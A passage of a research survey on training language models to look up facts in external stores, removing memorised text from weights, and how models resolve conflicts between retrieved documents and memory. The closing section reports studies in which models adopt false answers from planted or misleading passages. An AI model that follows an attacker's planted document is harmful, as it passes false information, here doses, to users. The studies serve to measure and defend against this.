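To test this, Feldman and colleagues prevented Co-LMLM from producing the markers that trigger a lookup. These are the results for the 360-million-weight models trained only on Wikipedia:

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM with store | Co-LMLM without store |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| TriviaQA | 7.5 | 31.4 | 6.0 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 0.3 | 21.2 | 0.7 |
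| T-REx | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| FactScore | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that Co-LMLM "genuinely shifts factual knowledge from model weights to the external memory". The large fall on PopQA is weak evidence for this. The ordinary model also scores low, so its weights held little knowledge to shift, and the fall mostly measures how much the store adds. Measuring what masking kept out of the weights requires comparing Co-LMLM without its store to the ordinary model. On PopQA, they differ by 2.7 points, and the ordinary model's score alone has a margin of error of 1.9. At 135 million weights, their scores are nearly the same, at 15.4 for Co-LMLM and 15.2 for the ordinary model.

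T-REx is more informative because the ordinary model does well on it. Without its store, Co-LMLM scored about 40% lower than the ordinary model, so masking seems to have kept many facts out of its weights. Some of the remaining score probably comes from guessing, since a model can often complete a phrase like "is an Indian" with an occupation without knowing anything about the person. The test can't separate such guesses from memorised facts.

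On FactScore, Co-LMLM without its store did better than the ordinary model, which is unexpected if its weights hold less knowledge. This may be because FactScore measures the proportion of claims that are correct, so a model can improve its score by making safer claims. Without their store, Zhao and colleagues' four LMLM models reached 74% to 81% of the ordinary models' scores on T-REx, and two of them also beat their ordinary counterparts on FactScore. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights.

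Masking seems to matter more when there is more to memorise. After training on Wikipedia alone, the ordinary model and Co-LMLM without its store differed by 1.5 points on TriviaQA. After training on web text as well, the ordinary model scored 18.6 and Co-LMLM without its store scored 9.2. However, the extra text also left more knowledge in Co-LMLM's weights, as its score without the store rose from 6.0 to 9.2 on TriviaQA and from 27.4 to 33.3 on T-REx.

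Even a score near zero would not prove that the knowledge was absent. With lookups blocked, the model has to continue from the point where it was trained to request a fact, and it has had little practice recalling one. A stronger test would briefly train it to answer some questions from memory, then check whether it could answer others it had not been trained on.

### How facts still reach the weights

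Some facts stay in the weights by design. Feldman and colleagues' annotation rules leave common knowledge unmarked, so the model memorises that Paris is the capital of France but should look up the year of the Battle of Gettysburg. An operator therefore can't count on controlling the best-known facts through the store.

Other facts get into the weights by mistake. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, annotators missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If every mention had the same chance of being missed, a fact that appeared 1,000 times in a corpus would go unmarked about 26 times. Some generated questions also revealed facts from later in the document, which the model could learn from the question.

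*Search From the Start* (Ponkshe, Je and colleagues, 2026) describes QueryLM, a set of models with 360 million to 3.3 billion weights that learn during pretraining to use web search. An annotator inserts search queries into ordinary documents, and software adds passages from a collection of 134 million web documents. The training loss excludes those passages but still includes the facts in the original document. If a passage contains the next fact, the model can copy it. If not, training pushes the model to store the fact in its weights as usual.

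In one version, the researchers replaced the search results with summaries of the training document itself, which always contained the answer. They then measured the model's perplexity on new documents. Perplexity is the model's average uncertainty about the next token, so lower is better.

| Retrieved text during training | Perplexity without retrieved text | Perplexity with it |
|---|---|---|
| Real search results | 7.96 | 7.44 |
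| Summaries containing the answer | 10.17 | 5.03 |

The model that could always copy the answer during training relied far more on the supplied text and did much worse without it. But it answered fewer single-step questions correctly with a real search engine, 9.7% against 12.2%, perhaps because real results often lack the answer. It also did slightly worse on general language tests. Training a model to depend completely on its store may make it perform worse when the store is incomplete.

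QueryLM also does worse than ordinary models when neither has search, but this doesn't by itself show that it memorised less. The researchers trained both kinds of model with the same amount of computing, and part of QueryLM's went to processing search results. At 3.3 billion weights, QueryLM trained on 64 billion tokens of documents and the ordinary model on 99.8 billion.

### Adding lookups to an existing model

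Pretraining from scratch is expensive, and most organisations start from a model that someone else has trained. In *KARLA*, Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026) fine-tuned existing Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion weights to query a database that the operator already has. They used YAGO, which holds 109 million facts, for general knowledge and the smaller PrimeKG database for medicine.

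GPT-5 mini wrote 36,929 short paragraphs from sampled YAGO facts, with the lookups already in place. The researchers fine-tuned the models on these paragraphs and left the retrieved values out of the loss, as in an LMLM. Each of the 99 relations became a single new token, so a model can't look up a relation that doesn't exist. When a model outputs a subject's name, separate software finds the matching entry in YAGO and returns the value with a short description.

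On PopQA, the 8-billion-weight model scored 80.6 with YAGO. With every lookup set to fail, it scored 27.2, compared with 27.3 for the original Qwen model, which had no search. Masking during fine-tuning had not removed the knowledge in the weights from pretraining. The smallest model scored 78.6 with YAGO, so model size hardly mattered with a good store.

Those scores come from favourable conditions, though. The researchers replaced ambiguous names in the questions with exact Wikipedia titles. They also gave the model a description of the person or thing being asked about, which might contain the answer if the question was about someone's occupation. Without descriptions, the 8-billion-weight model still scored 66.4, compared with 58.7 for a version of RAG that placed the relevant YAGO facts in an ordinary model's context.

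KARLA's answers still reflected changes to its store. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and replaced all the facts about each with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris, for example, might receive London's population and area. Without further training, the 4-billion-weight KARLA model gave the new value 96.1% of the time, compared with 87.3% for RAG with the same model. For the most popular quarter of entities, where the model's own knowledge is presumably strongest, RAG's rate was only 77.8%, while KARLA's was 95.6%.

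KARLA can therefore take updates even if its weights still hold facts. But if an operator deletes an entry, the model will answer from its weights, because Crespin and colleagues made 10% of lookups fail during training to teach it to fall back on its own knowledge. Co-LMLM also continues without the store when it finds no close enough match, but its weights should hold fewer of the deleted facts.

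### Memory that people can't read

A model can look up vectors as well as text. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduces Engram, which stores vectors in large tables. A fixed formula converts the last few tokens, such as a person's name, into row numbers. The model fetches those rows, multiplies them by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well they fit the context, and adds the result to its internal representation. Training sets the contents of the tables along with the rest of the weights.

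This approach has worked at a larger scale than the text-based designs. A 27-billion-weight model with Engram beat a model without it that was the same size and used the same amount of computation, by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and by 5.0 on a set of reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues also moved a table of 100 billion weights from the processors' memory to the host computer's, which slowed the system by less than 3%. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) argues that stores of raw text compress knowledge poorly and are hard to scale to large training corpora, which is a reason to prefer learned memories like this.

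But Engram gives an operator little of the control that a text store does. The row numbers depend only on the input, so an operator could log which rows each request used, but the rows are lists of numbers that can't be translated into statements. Unrelated phrases can also share a row, so erasing one to remove a fact could disturb others. Feldman and colleagues describe this kind of memory as "not directly inspectable or editable", and they include both Engram and *Memory Layers at Scale*, an earlier design with learned keys and values. The knowledge in such a table is still parametric, so moving the table to another part of the computer doesn't give an operator the control that external text would.

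### Costs and the step to frontier scale

Marking up a corpus is a large job, but a developer can reuse the result for several models. The added queries and passages also make training longer. Ponkshe and colleagues' web corpus grew by 56%, from 65.1 billion tokens to 101.5 billion. Keeping only the two best queries in each document could roughly halve the training compute, but on Wikipedia this cut the share of single-step questions answered correctly from 12.2% to 5.6%.

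Further training can also disrupt Co-LMLM's lookups, because the addresses in its store are the model's own internal states, which training changes. A hospital that fine-tuned the model on its own records might have to recompute the address of every entry to keep lookups working. Feldman and colleagues list this as an open problem. It would matter because developers nearly always train a model further before releasing it.

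Nobody has yet shown that the approach works in a frontier model. The largest model trained from scratch with one of these text-based designs is QueryLM, at 3.3 billion weights. Its results suggest that the gain in accuracy may shrink as models grow. Ponkshe and colleagues gave QueryLM and ordinary models the same fine-tuning, then tested both with search on questions that require combining several facts. At 400 million weights, QueryLM scored 16.8 and the ordinary model 12.5. At 1.4 billion the scores were 20.2 and 19.0, and at 3.3 billion both scored 21.7. Before fine-tuning, QueryLM was still ahead at the largest size, by 14.9 to 11.2.

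If the accuracy gain disappears in larger models, control would be the main reason left to use this kind of training, and control may also become harder to achieve. Feldman and colleagues note that a model's recall improves with its size and with how often a fact appears in training. A frontier model trained on trillions of tokens would then memorise more from the few mentions that annotators miss than Co-LMLM did with its 360 million weights at most.

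## Which knowledge can leave the weights

Training a model to look things up can keep some facts, such as birth dates, out of its weights. But a doctor working out a dose also uses concepts (what kidney failure is), skills (adjusting the dose for it) and judgement (noticing that a guideline doesn't fit the patient). How much knowledge an operator can move out of the weights depends on how far facts, concepts, skills and judgement can be separated from one another.

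### How many facts fit in the weights

Researchers measure stored facts in bits. A fact with two equally likely values takes one bit to store, and a fact with eight takes three. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people and calculated how many bits the weights must hold to explain the models' accuracy. They found about 2 bits per weight when each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it had appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

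Other experiments give different figures. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6 bits per weight with random sequences. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 for small models trained on random labels. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) found 2.04 to 2.19 on their larger datasets. The figure evidently depends on the data and the training, so it is useful only for rough estimates. Even so, a frontier model clearly has room for a great many facts in its weights.

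Facts also take less space when a rule connects them. Basareh and colleagues built datasets in which some relations followed from others, as "grandmother" follows from "mother" and "parent". Memorising these took a smaller model than memorising random facts, because a model that has learned the rule doesn't have to store each grandmother separately. But an operator who removes one fact may leave others from which the model can infer it.

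### The limit that a tool avoids

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, proved that the number of weights limits how many facts a model can memorise, but not how many it can look up. Like the entries in the LMLM's store, each of their facts has three parts, here a name, an attribute and a value. A model with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has at most $2^{bP}$ possible settings, and it needs a different setting for every set of facts it might have to memorise. Counting those sets gives

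$$P \geq \frac{|\mathcal{N}|}{b} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \log_2 |\mathcal{V}_a|,$$

where $|\mathcal{N}|$ is the number of names, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attributes and $|\mathcal{V}_a|$ is the number of values that attribute $a$ can take.

Houliston and colleagues used test data with 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. One person's four facts therefore take 2.81 + 14.04 + 7.73 + 6.64 = 31.22 bits. If each weight holds 2 bits in practice, storing these facts takes 15.6 weights per person, or 15.6 million for a million people. The small models they trained needed about twice as many weights.

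They designed a network of at most eight layers that uses a database to answer any such question. It identifies the attribute, writes the start of a query, copies the name from the question, and then copies the value the database returns. The network's size depends on the number of attributes, but not on the number of people or values, so adding another million people enlarges only the database.

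The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. When Houliston and colleagues trained small models to use a database, the models learned a general method of querying only once the data contained about 1,000 facts. With fewer facts, the models memorised the answers despite having the tool, and did badly on a new database. So a model trained with a tool won't necessarily depend on it.

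They also fine-tuned existing models of up to 8 billion weights on up to 50,000 facts. Memorising the facts lowered scores, especially in the smaller models, on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for passages. Learning to query the database took fewer than 20 training steps and left the scores almost unchanged. A database can therefore save space and protect the model's other abilities when the facts have a clear name and attribute.

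### Removing memorised text from a trained model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to separate memory from reasoning inside a trained model by examining how the loss responds to small changes in the weights (*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, 2025). A change that damages the model's grammar raises the loss on nearly every text, while one that damages its memory of a single poem raises the loss sharply on that poem but hardly affects the average over many texts. Directions in the weights along which the average loss curves only slightly are therefore likely to hold memorised text.

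To find these directions, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, an open-weight model. For each weight matrix $W$ in the MLP blocks, they recorded the inputs and the gradients, which show how changes in the matrix's output would affect the loss. They then rewrote the matrix as a sum of components,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top,$$

where $v_j$ is a pattern in the inputs, $u_i$ is a pattern in the gradients, and $C_{ij}$ is the amount of that pairing in the matrix. Each component's curvature is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, the strength of the gradient pattern times the strength of the input pattern.

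In three late layers, the researchers kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. With three components of curvature 5, 3 and 2, for example, they would keep the first two and remove the third. The method needs no list of texts to forget, although the researchers used some known memorised passages to choose the layers and the threshold.

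Before the edit, the model could continue 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages word for word. Afterwards it could continue 3.4%. On famous quotations that had played no part in tuning the method, the rate fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. An earlier unlearning method, trained on examples of what to forget, left 60% of the quotations intact. The effect on other tasks varied:

| Task | Share of original score kept |
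|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |

The mathematical losses seem to come largely from arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original model, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. A calculator could fix this, but only if the model used it for such easy sums. The edit may have erased memorised sums like this one, or it may have removed directions that were part of a precise method of calculating.

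The edit reduced accuracy most on rare facts. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed. This suits moving facts out of the weights quite well, since rare facts are the ones a model most needs to look up. The open-book result is also encouraging, because the model could still read answers from a document after losing some of its ability to recall them.

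But the edited model kept at least 74% of its closed-book scores, so we can't tell from the experiment how well a model with very little stored knowledge would read. Merullo and colleagues also don't claim to have erased the memorised text completely, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

### The cognitive core

Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* connects the experiment to a proposal by Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that training on the internet does two unrelated things. It fills a model with knowledge, and it builds the circuits that let the model solve problems. He would like to remove much of the knowledge, leaving what he calls the "cognitive core". He guesses that a billion weights could be enough for this core, and that in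 20 years such a model could hold a productive conversation, recognise when it didn't know a fact, and look it up.

His reasons are more about ability than control. He thinks models rely on memorised knowledge and so do badly on tasks unlike anything on the internet. He argues that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to find general patterns.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, predicts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He accepts that carrying unnecessary knowledge takes computing power, and that many tasks need only a "Minimum Viable Knowledge Base". But he doubts that knowledge hinders a model, and he finds it hard to separate knowledge from intelligence. He writes that a version of himself that was equally clever but knew far less would "effectively be kind of dumb".

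There is good evidence that storage and reasoning can improve separately. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes models that pass text through the same layers several times. Their capacity to store facts was about 2 bits per weight with or without looping. Yet a looped model with 2.6 billion weights scored 90.9 on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 62.3 for an ordinary Qwen3 model with 8 billion.

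Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, found a similar split across generations of models. Reasoning ability per weight has risen quickly, but newer models answered obscure factual questions no better than older ones of the same size. Neither result shows that a model can reason without much knowledge. The looped model had trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, and Li deliberately asked about facts such as the founding years of little-known institutions, which few people need to reason.

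Karpathy's complaint about memory has some support too. When he replaced a standard component with his own version in a small chatbot program, coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. Mowshowitz has noticed the same habit but attributes it to the models' inability to take correction. The results with KARLA favour Mowshowitz's explanation, since fine-tuning taught it to follow a changed database without removing the knowledge in its weights.

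Making a model smaller would not necessarily force it to generalise, either. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they run out of room and only then start learning general patterns, which fits Karpathy's argument. But current models are already past that point, since one with 8 billion weights takes up about 32 gigabytes and trained on about 7 terabytes of text. A small core could also still hold many facts. At 2 bits per weight, a billion weights could store the four facts from Houliston and colleagues' test for 64 million people, if they did nothing else. Its developers would have to keep facts out by choosing the training data or the loss.

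Karpathy wants the core to keep a "basic curriculum", because a model that looked up everything couldn't think in its head. He and Mowshowitz therefore disagree mainly about how large the curriculum must be. On the present evidence, obscure facts can leave the weights, but a good deal of common knowledge probably has to stay. To find out how much, researchers would have to train models with different amounts of background knowledge, give them all the same external store, and compare their reasoning.

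Separating storage from reasoning doesn't by itself make the storage readable. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model that keeps 196 billion weights in Engram tables to separate memorising from computing, but people can't read the tables' rows.

### Procedures written as files

Some skills can move into text as well. Anthropic's Agent Skills, introduced in 2025, are folders of instructions for an AI agent. Each folder has a main file with a name, a short description and the steps of a task, and can also include reference documents and programs. The agent initially sees only the names and descriptions. If a skill seems relevant to the task, the agent opens its main file, and then any other files it needs.

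A hospital could write such a file for adjusting doses to kidney function. In it, the hospital might instruct the assistant to find the latest blood test, run a program that estimates kidney function, compare the result with a table, and consult a pharmacist if the estimate is below a certain threshold. The pharmacist could read the order of the steps and change the threshold. The file could also include the reason for each step, which MYCIN's rules often left out.

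MYCIN's engine applied its rules exactly as written, but a language model has to interpret the file. The model has to recognise that a question about a frail patient's painkiller calls for the kidney procedure, even if nobody mentions kidneys. If the file requires a "recent" blood test, the model must decide whether last month's is recent enough for someone who became ill yesterday. A program in the folder can do the arithmetic reliably, but the model still chooses which numbers to give it.

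Writing down general advice may not help much with this. In *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling*, Hao, Jin and colleagues gave models different kinds of written experience with tools. Knowledge from specific instances helped a lot, while abstract knowledge about intentions had limited benefits. A hospital might therefore do better to add worked cases to its file than to tell the model to use good judgement. The cases would make some of the pharmacist's judgement readable, but the model would still have to decide which case a new patient resembled.

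### What a model must know to look something up

In Houliston and colleagues' proof, the model needs very little knowledge because the question always contains the exact name to search for. Doctors' questions often don't. Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can start antibiotics. The pharmacy's database may have an entry on the interaction between warfarin and the particular antibiotic, but the model will search for it only if it first identifies a possible interaction. If it looks up only the antibiotic's usual dose, it will find the correct dose but miss the interaction.

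Li ran into a related problem when using GPT-5 to write factual questions of varying difficulty. About 82% of the questions fell into the two easiest of seven levels, however obscure Li told the model to make them. Li concluded that a model can't reliably write such questions beyond the limits of its own knowledge. Searching is easier in one respect, because the first results can supply names for the next query. But the model still needs enough knowledge to start in the right area and recognise a useful result. Filtering hazardous topics out of training data may therefore make a model worse at searching for them, even for someone with permission.

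The model then has to decide whether to trust the result. MemToC, a test described on Hugging Face's *Daily Papers*, compares models' remembered answers with tool results that the researchers know to be right or wrong. A model will repeat the tool's errors if it always trusts the tool, and will reject valid corrections if it always trusts its memory. In the hospital, remembering the old limit of 40 mg could help the assistant catch a typing error of 2,000 mg, but it could also make it doubt the new limit of 20 mg.

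Approximate knowledge may be enough to catch the worst errors, and it takes much less space than exact knowledge. Li estimates that storing a founding year within a 500-year span takes about 9 bits. Storing only the century would take about 2.3 bits and would still expose a date that was off by 300 years. A model that kept rough ranges and looked up exact values could reject the 2,000 mg dose and accept the 20 mg one. However, no training method yet cleanly separates rough ranges from exact values, and a rough range would not catch a plausible error, such as an outdated dose of 40 mg.

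## Whether changing a document changes the answer

Suppose the hospital's pharmacist has replaced the dosing page and the search finds the new one. The assistant now has 20 mg in its context and 40 mg in its weights. This disagreement between the supplied text and the model's parametric knowledge is called a context-memory conflict, and the update works only if the model follows the text.

### Measuring which answer wins

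To create a conflict, researchers usually ask a model a question without any documents and record its answer. They then supply a passage that supports a different answer, ask again, and count how often each answer wins. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, summarised the outcome as a memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

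where $p_o$ is how often the model gives its original answer and $p_s$ is how often it gives the substitute answer from the passage.

Suppose the assistant remembers the old maximum doses of 100 drugs, all of which have new limits. With the new pages in its context, it gives the new dose for 72 drugs, the old dose for 18 and some other figure for 10. The ratio is 18/(18 + 72) = 0.2, so a fifth of the answers that match either the old or the new dose come from memory. The formula leaves out the other ten answers. If the assistant gave the new dose for 40 drugs, the old dose for 10 and some other figure for 50, the ratio would still be 0.2, although the update would have failed for 60 drugs instead of 28. A hospital would also need to count how many answers match the new pages.

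Using a model to grade the answers can distort the count. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) describes a case in which a passage gave absurd advice on treating toothache at home, and a model repeated it faithfully. The reference answer was only that home treatment is possible. GPT-4o marked the response wrong because the advice was dangerous, so its own knowledge affected a grade that should have depended only on the reference.

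### Why early results disagreed

Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned Google's T5 model to answer questions from a retrieved passage, then replaced the answer wherever it appeared in the passage. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, but when asked whom the country fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. The memorization ratio, which measures how often the model gave the original answer rather than the substitute, was 29.5% on questions from the model's training and 27.1% on new questions whose answers had appeared in training. It was only 1.5% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, probably because the weights stored little that conflicted with the passage. The ratio also rose with model size, reaching at least 50% in the largest models on familiar answers. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity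 Venkata, 2026) summarises these results as models ignoring the document about 47% of the time, but the results vary too widely for a single figure to describe them.

Two years later, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found almost the opposite in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting each wrong answer, such as a paragraph about the royal palace and government offices of Néma, "capital of the Kingdom of France". They then gave each model two such passages and none supporting its original answer. In the cases where the model chose one of the two answers, ChatGPT kept its original answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9%.

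The quality of the passages explains much of the difference. Replacing one name leaves other details in the text that fit the old answer. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT a sentence in which London was the capital of the USA and contained the Washington Monument, it answered Washington D.C. In their tests, the same models resisted word swaps far more than fluent passages. Training also matters. Longpre and colleagues found that T5 relied more on memory if its training passages had often been irrelevant, because it had learned that passages might not help.

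This is a reason for the hospital to rewrite a page instead of changing one number. If the new limit is 20 mg but the next paragraph still describes taking two 20 mg tablets a day, the text supports both answers.

### What affects the choice in current models

Jeripity Venkata tested five recent models on 450 questions from PopQA, each with a sentence stating a wrong answer. In one condition, the model received only the sentence and the question. In another, it had answered the question earlier in the conversation. For 100 of the questions, the instructions also specified which source to use. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer from the sentence.

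| Model | Sentence alone | After answering | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The instruction made the largest difference. Without an instruction, most models accepted the sentence. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this. GPT-5.5 answered just 62% of the questions correctly without the sentence, but even for the best-known third of the subjects, it followed the sentence 98.7% of the time.

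The strength of the model's prior knowledge mattered more when it had already given an answer. In that case, GPT-5.5 switched to the wrong answer for 94.6% of the least-known subjects and 71.0% of the best-known. A doctor who asks for the dose first and then pastes in the new guideline may therefore get a different answer from one who supplies the guideline at the start.

These tests used single sentences, and a well-argued passage is harder for a model to ignore. Sun and colleagues gave models passages that agreed with their own answers, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. For a question about the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, a plausible contradiction might attribute the grooves to the planet's gravity, while an absurd one described a dance party. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% with passages that agreed, 71.8% with absurd contradictions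 and 33.7% with plausible ones. GPT-5.5 did much better in Jeripity Venkata's test, but the model was also told that the document might contain errors, and the document offered no evidence.

A model's memory can also interfere with its use of a document. When Sun and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower when the passage absurdly contradicted its knowledge than when the two matched. The conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy out the relevant sentence. An assistant that first quotes the dosing line might therefore follow an update more reliably than one that goes straight to a recommendation, though none of these studies tested this on doses.

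Small differences in wording can have a large effect on whether a model answers from the text it is given or from memory. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context*, gave 31 open-weight models statements such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question. For some models, rephrasing the question changed the share of answers that gave the remembered capital by as much as 95 percentage points. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same kind of filler often had the opposite effect.

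Larger models generally gave the remembered answer more often, but later training also changed how often a model did so. The finished Qwen3 models gave it 12.7 points less often than their base models, while the Ministral-3 Instruct models gave it 20.9 points more often than theirs. A hospital can't assume that a new version of its assistant will treat the same documents the same way.

The number of passages on each side matters when a store contains both old and new text. Xie and colleagues varied this number, using passages that either supported the model's original answer or contradicted it. This is how often ChatGPT and GPT-4 kept their original answer:

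| Supporting passages | Contradicting passages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

GPT-4 kept its answer half the time when one passage supported it and two contradicted it. If these results carry over to newer models, one forgotten handbook page that gives 40 mg could undo much of the effect of two new pages that give 20 mg.

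### When the model does its own searching

A model that searches for itself may not read the page that contains the update. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, including 62 from US drug labels. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, with its normal web search. It correctly answered 93.5% of the plain questions it didn't decline. But across all types of question, in 53.6% of the cases in which it searched, it opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. When asked to check whether Alex Chriss was the head of PayPal, it searched once, opened no page and said he was, although his successor had started five months earlier.

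The researchers also gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same fixed set of search results. Answers were outdated 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page and 1.3% when it had opened and cited one. Some of this gap may reflect differences between models, since the weakest model also opened the fewest pages. In a more direct test, the researchers put the right page into the prompt for 50 claims about sport. Google's gemma-4-31b had endorsed 14 of the outdated claims when it had to find the page itself, and endorsed none when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller qwen3-8b improved only from 16 errors in 49 to 8.

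An operator can eliminate part of this problem by having software insert the full passage, as the retrieval pipeline does, instead of letting the model decide what to open. The remaining errors come from how the model uses the text it receives.

### Inside the model

To study those errors, Walters and colleagues used two methods that estimate which answer a network ranks highest at each layer. One is the logit lens, which converts the model's internal representation at an intermediate layer into a prediction as if it were the final layer. The test facts were football transfers. In qwen3-8b's failures, the new club ranked above the old one in some of the upper layers, but the old club overtook it in the last few. The page had raised the new club's score without lowering the old club's enough. In gemma-4-31b's failures, the old club was ahead throughout.

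However, each prompt also contained a list of facts that named the old club, so the page contradicted other text in the prompt as well as the weights. The lenses also show only the point at which an answer takes the lead. Fouilhé and colleagues, whose prompts had no such list, also found that the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network.

Other researchers have looked for the parts of the model responsible. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one position in the text to another. According to Sun and colleagues, Jin and colleagues reported in 2024 that some heads mainly carry remembered answers and others mainly carry answers from the context. Disabling or adjusting the right heads could then make the model favor one source over the other. But as Fouilhé and colleagues recount, a 2025 study by Gaotang Li and colleagues found that these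 "memory heads" and "context heads" can switch roles when the conflict between memory and context changes only slightly. The effect of adjusting several heads together also isn't simply the sum of their separate effects. So an operator probably couldn't disable a fixed set of heads and have the model follow documents from then on.

### Making models follow the text

Training can greatly reduce reliance on memory. Longpre and colleagues added passages with substituted answers to T5's training data and trained the model to give the substitute. The memorization ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. On unaltered questions whose answers had not appeared in training, accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0%, evidently because the model had learned to rely more on the passage. Fine-tuning likewise taught KARLA to follow its store.

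Contrastive decoding instead changes how software picks the next token, so it needs no training. The software runs the model with and without the passage and compares the scores it gives each possible token. In a common version, known as context-aware decoding, the adjusted score of a token $w$ is

$$s(w) = (1+\alpha)\, s_{\text{with}}(w) - \alpha\, s_{\text{without}}(w),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose that the passage raises the score of "20" from 0.5 to 2.0 and lowers the score of "40" from 3.0 to 2.5. Ordinary decoding would still choose "40". With $\alpha = 1$, "20" gets 2 × 2.0 − 0.5 = 3.5 and "40" gets 2 × 2.5 − 3.0 = 2.0, so the new dose wins. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reports that a method of this kind was effective on questions with substituted answers. It roughly doubles the computation,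 and the operator needs access to the model's token scores, which commercial services may not provide.

Both methods favour the text whether or not it is true. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the model more selective. Their system scores how closely a passage matches the question's topic, how factually consistent the two are, and how likely the model is to know the answer without help, then converts the scores into vectors and adds them to the model's input. Compared with ordinary prompting, this reduced the rate at which misleading passages overrode correct answers by 29.3 points and helped the model use passages that filled gaps in its knowledge. But the model could remember an outdated dose as confidently as a correct one, and none of the three scores shows whether the passage is a correction or a mistake.

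### The danger of an obedient model

An assistant that always follows its documents will also follow a false page that an attacker has planted. Asking the model to check the passage first can make matters worse. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) wrote a true and a false passage for each of 3,629 questions about news events. A baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and give whichever answer it believed. The Verify prompt told it to check whether the passage was reliable, then either answer from the passage or decline.

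On events from before the models' training ended, Verify raised the share of false answers that GPT-5.1 adopted from 42.7% to 74.8%, and the share that o4-mini adopted from 33.9% to 87.0%. When the passages were true, Verify lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because the model declined to answer.

The instruction to answer from the passage caused the problem. On 902 more recent questions, models told to put the passage first, with no check, adopted false answers more often than at baseline, and adding the check reduced this. Another prompt warned of misleading passages and told the models to put their own knowledge first. On the older events, it restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that Verify had displaced, and accuracy on true passages barely changed.

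That result doesn't show that the prompt is safe to use when documents are updated. The true passages about older events described things the models could have learned in training, so few of them would have contradicted what the models had firmly learned. Monday's guideline does contradict it, and an instruction to put memory first might make the model answer 40 mg again. Memory also offers little protection against false documents on recent subjects. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers about events after the end of training, even under the baseline prompt.

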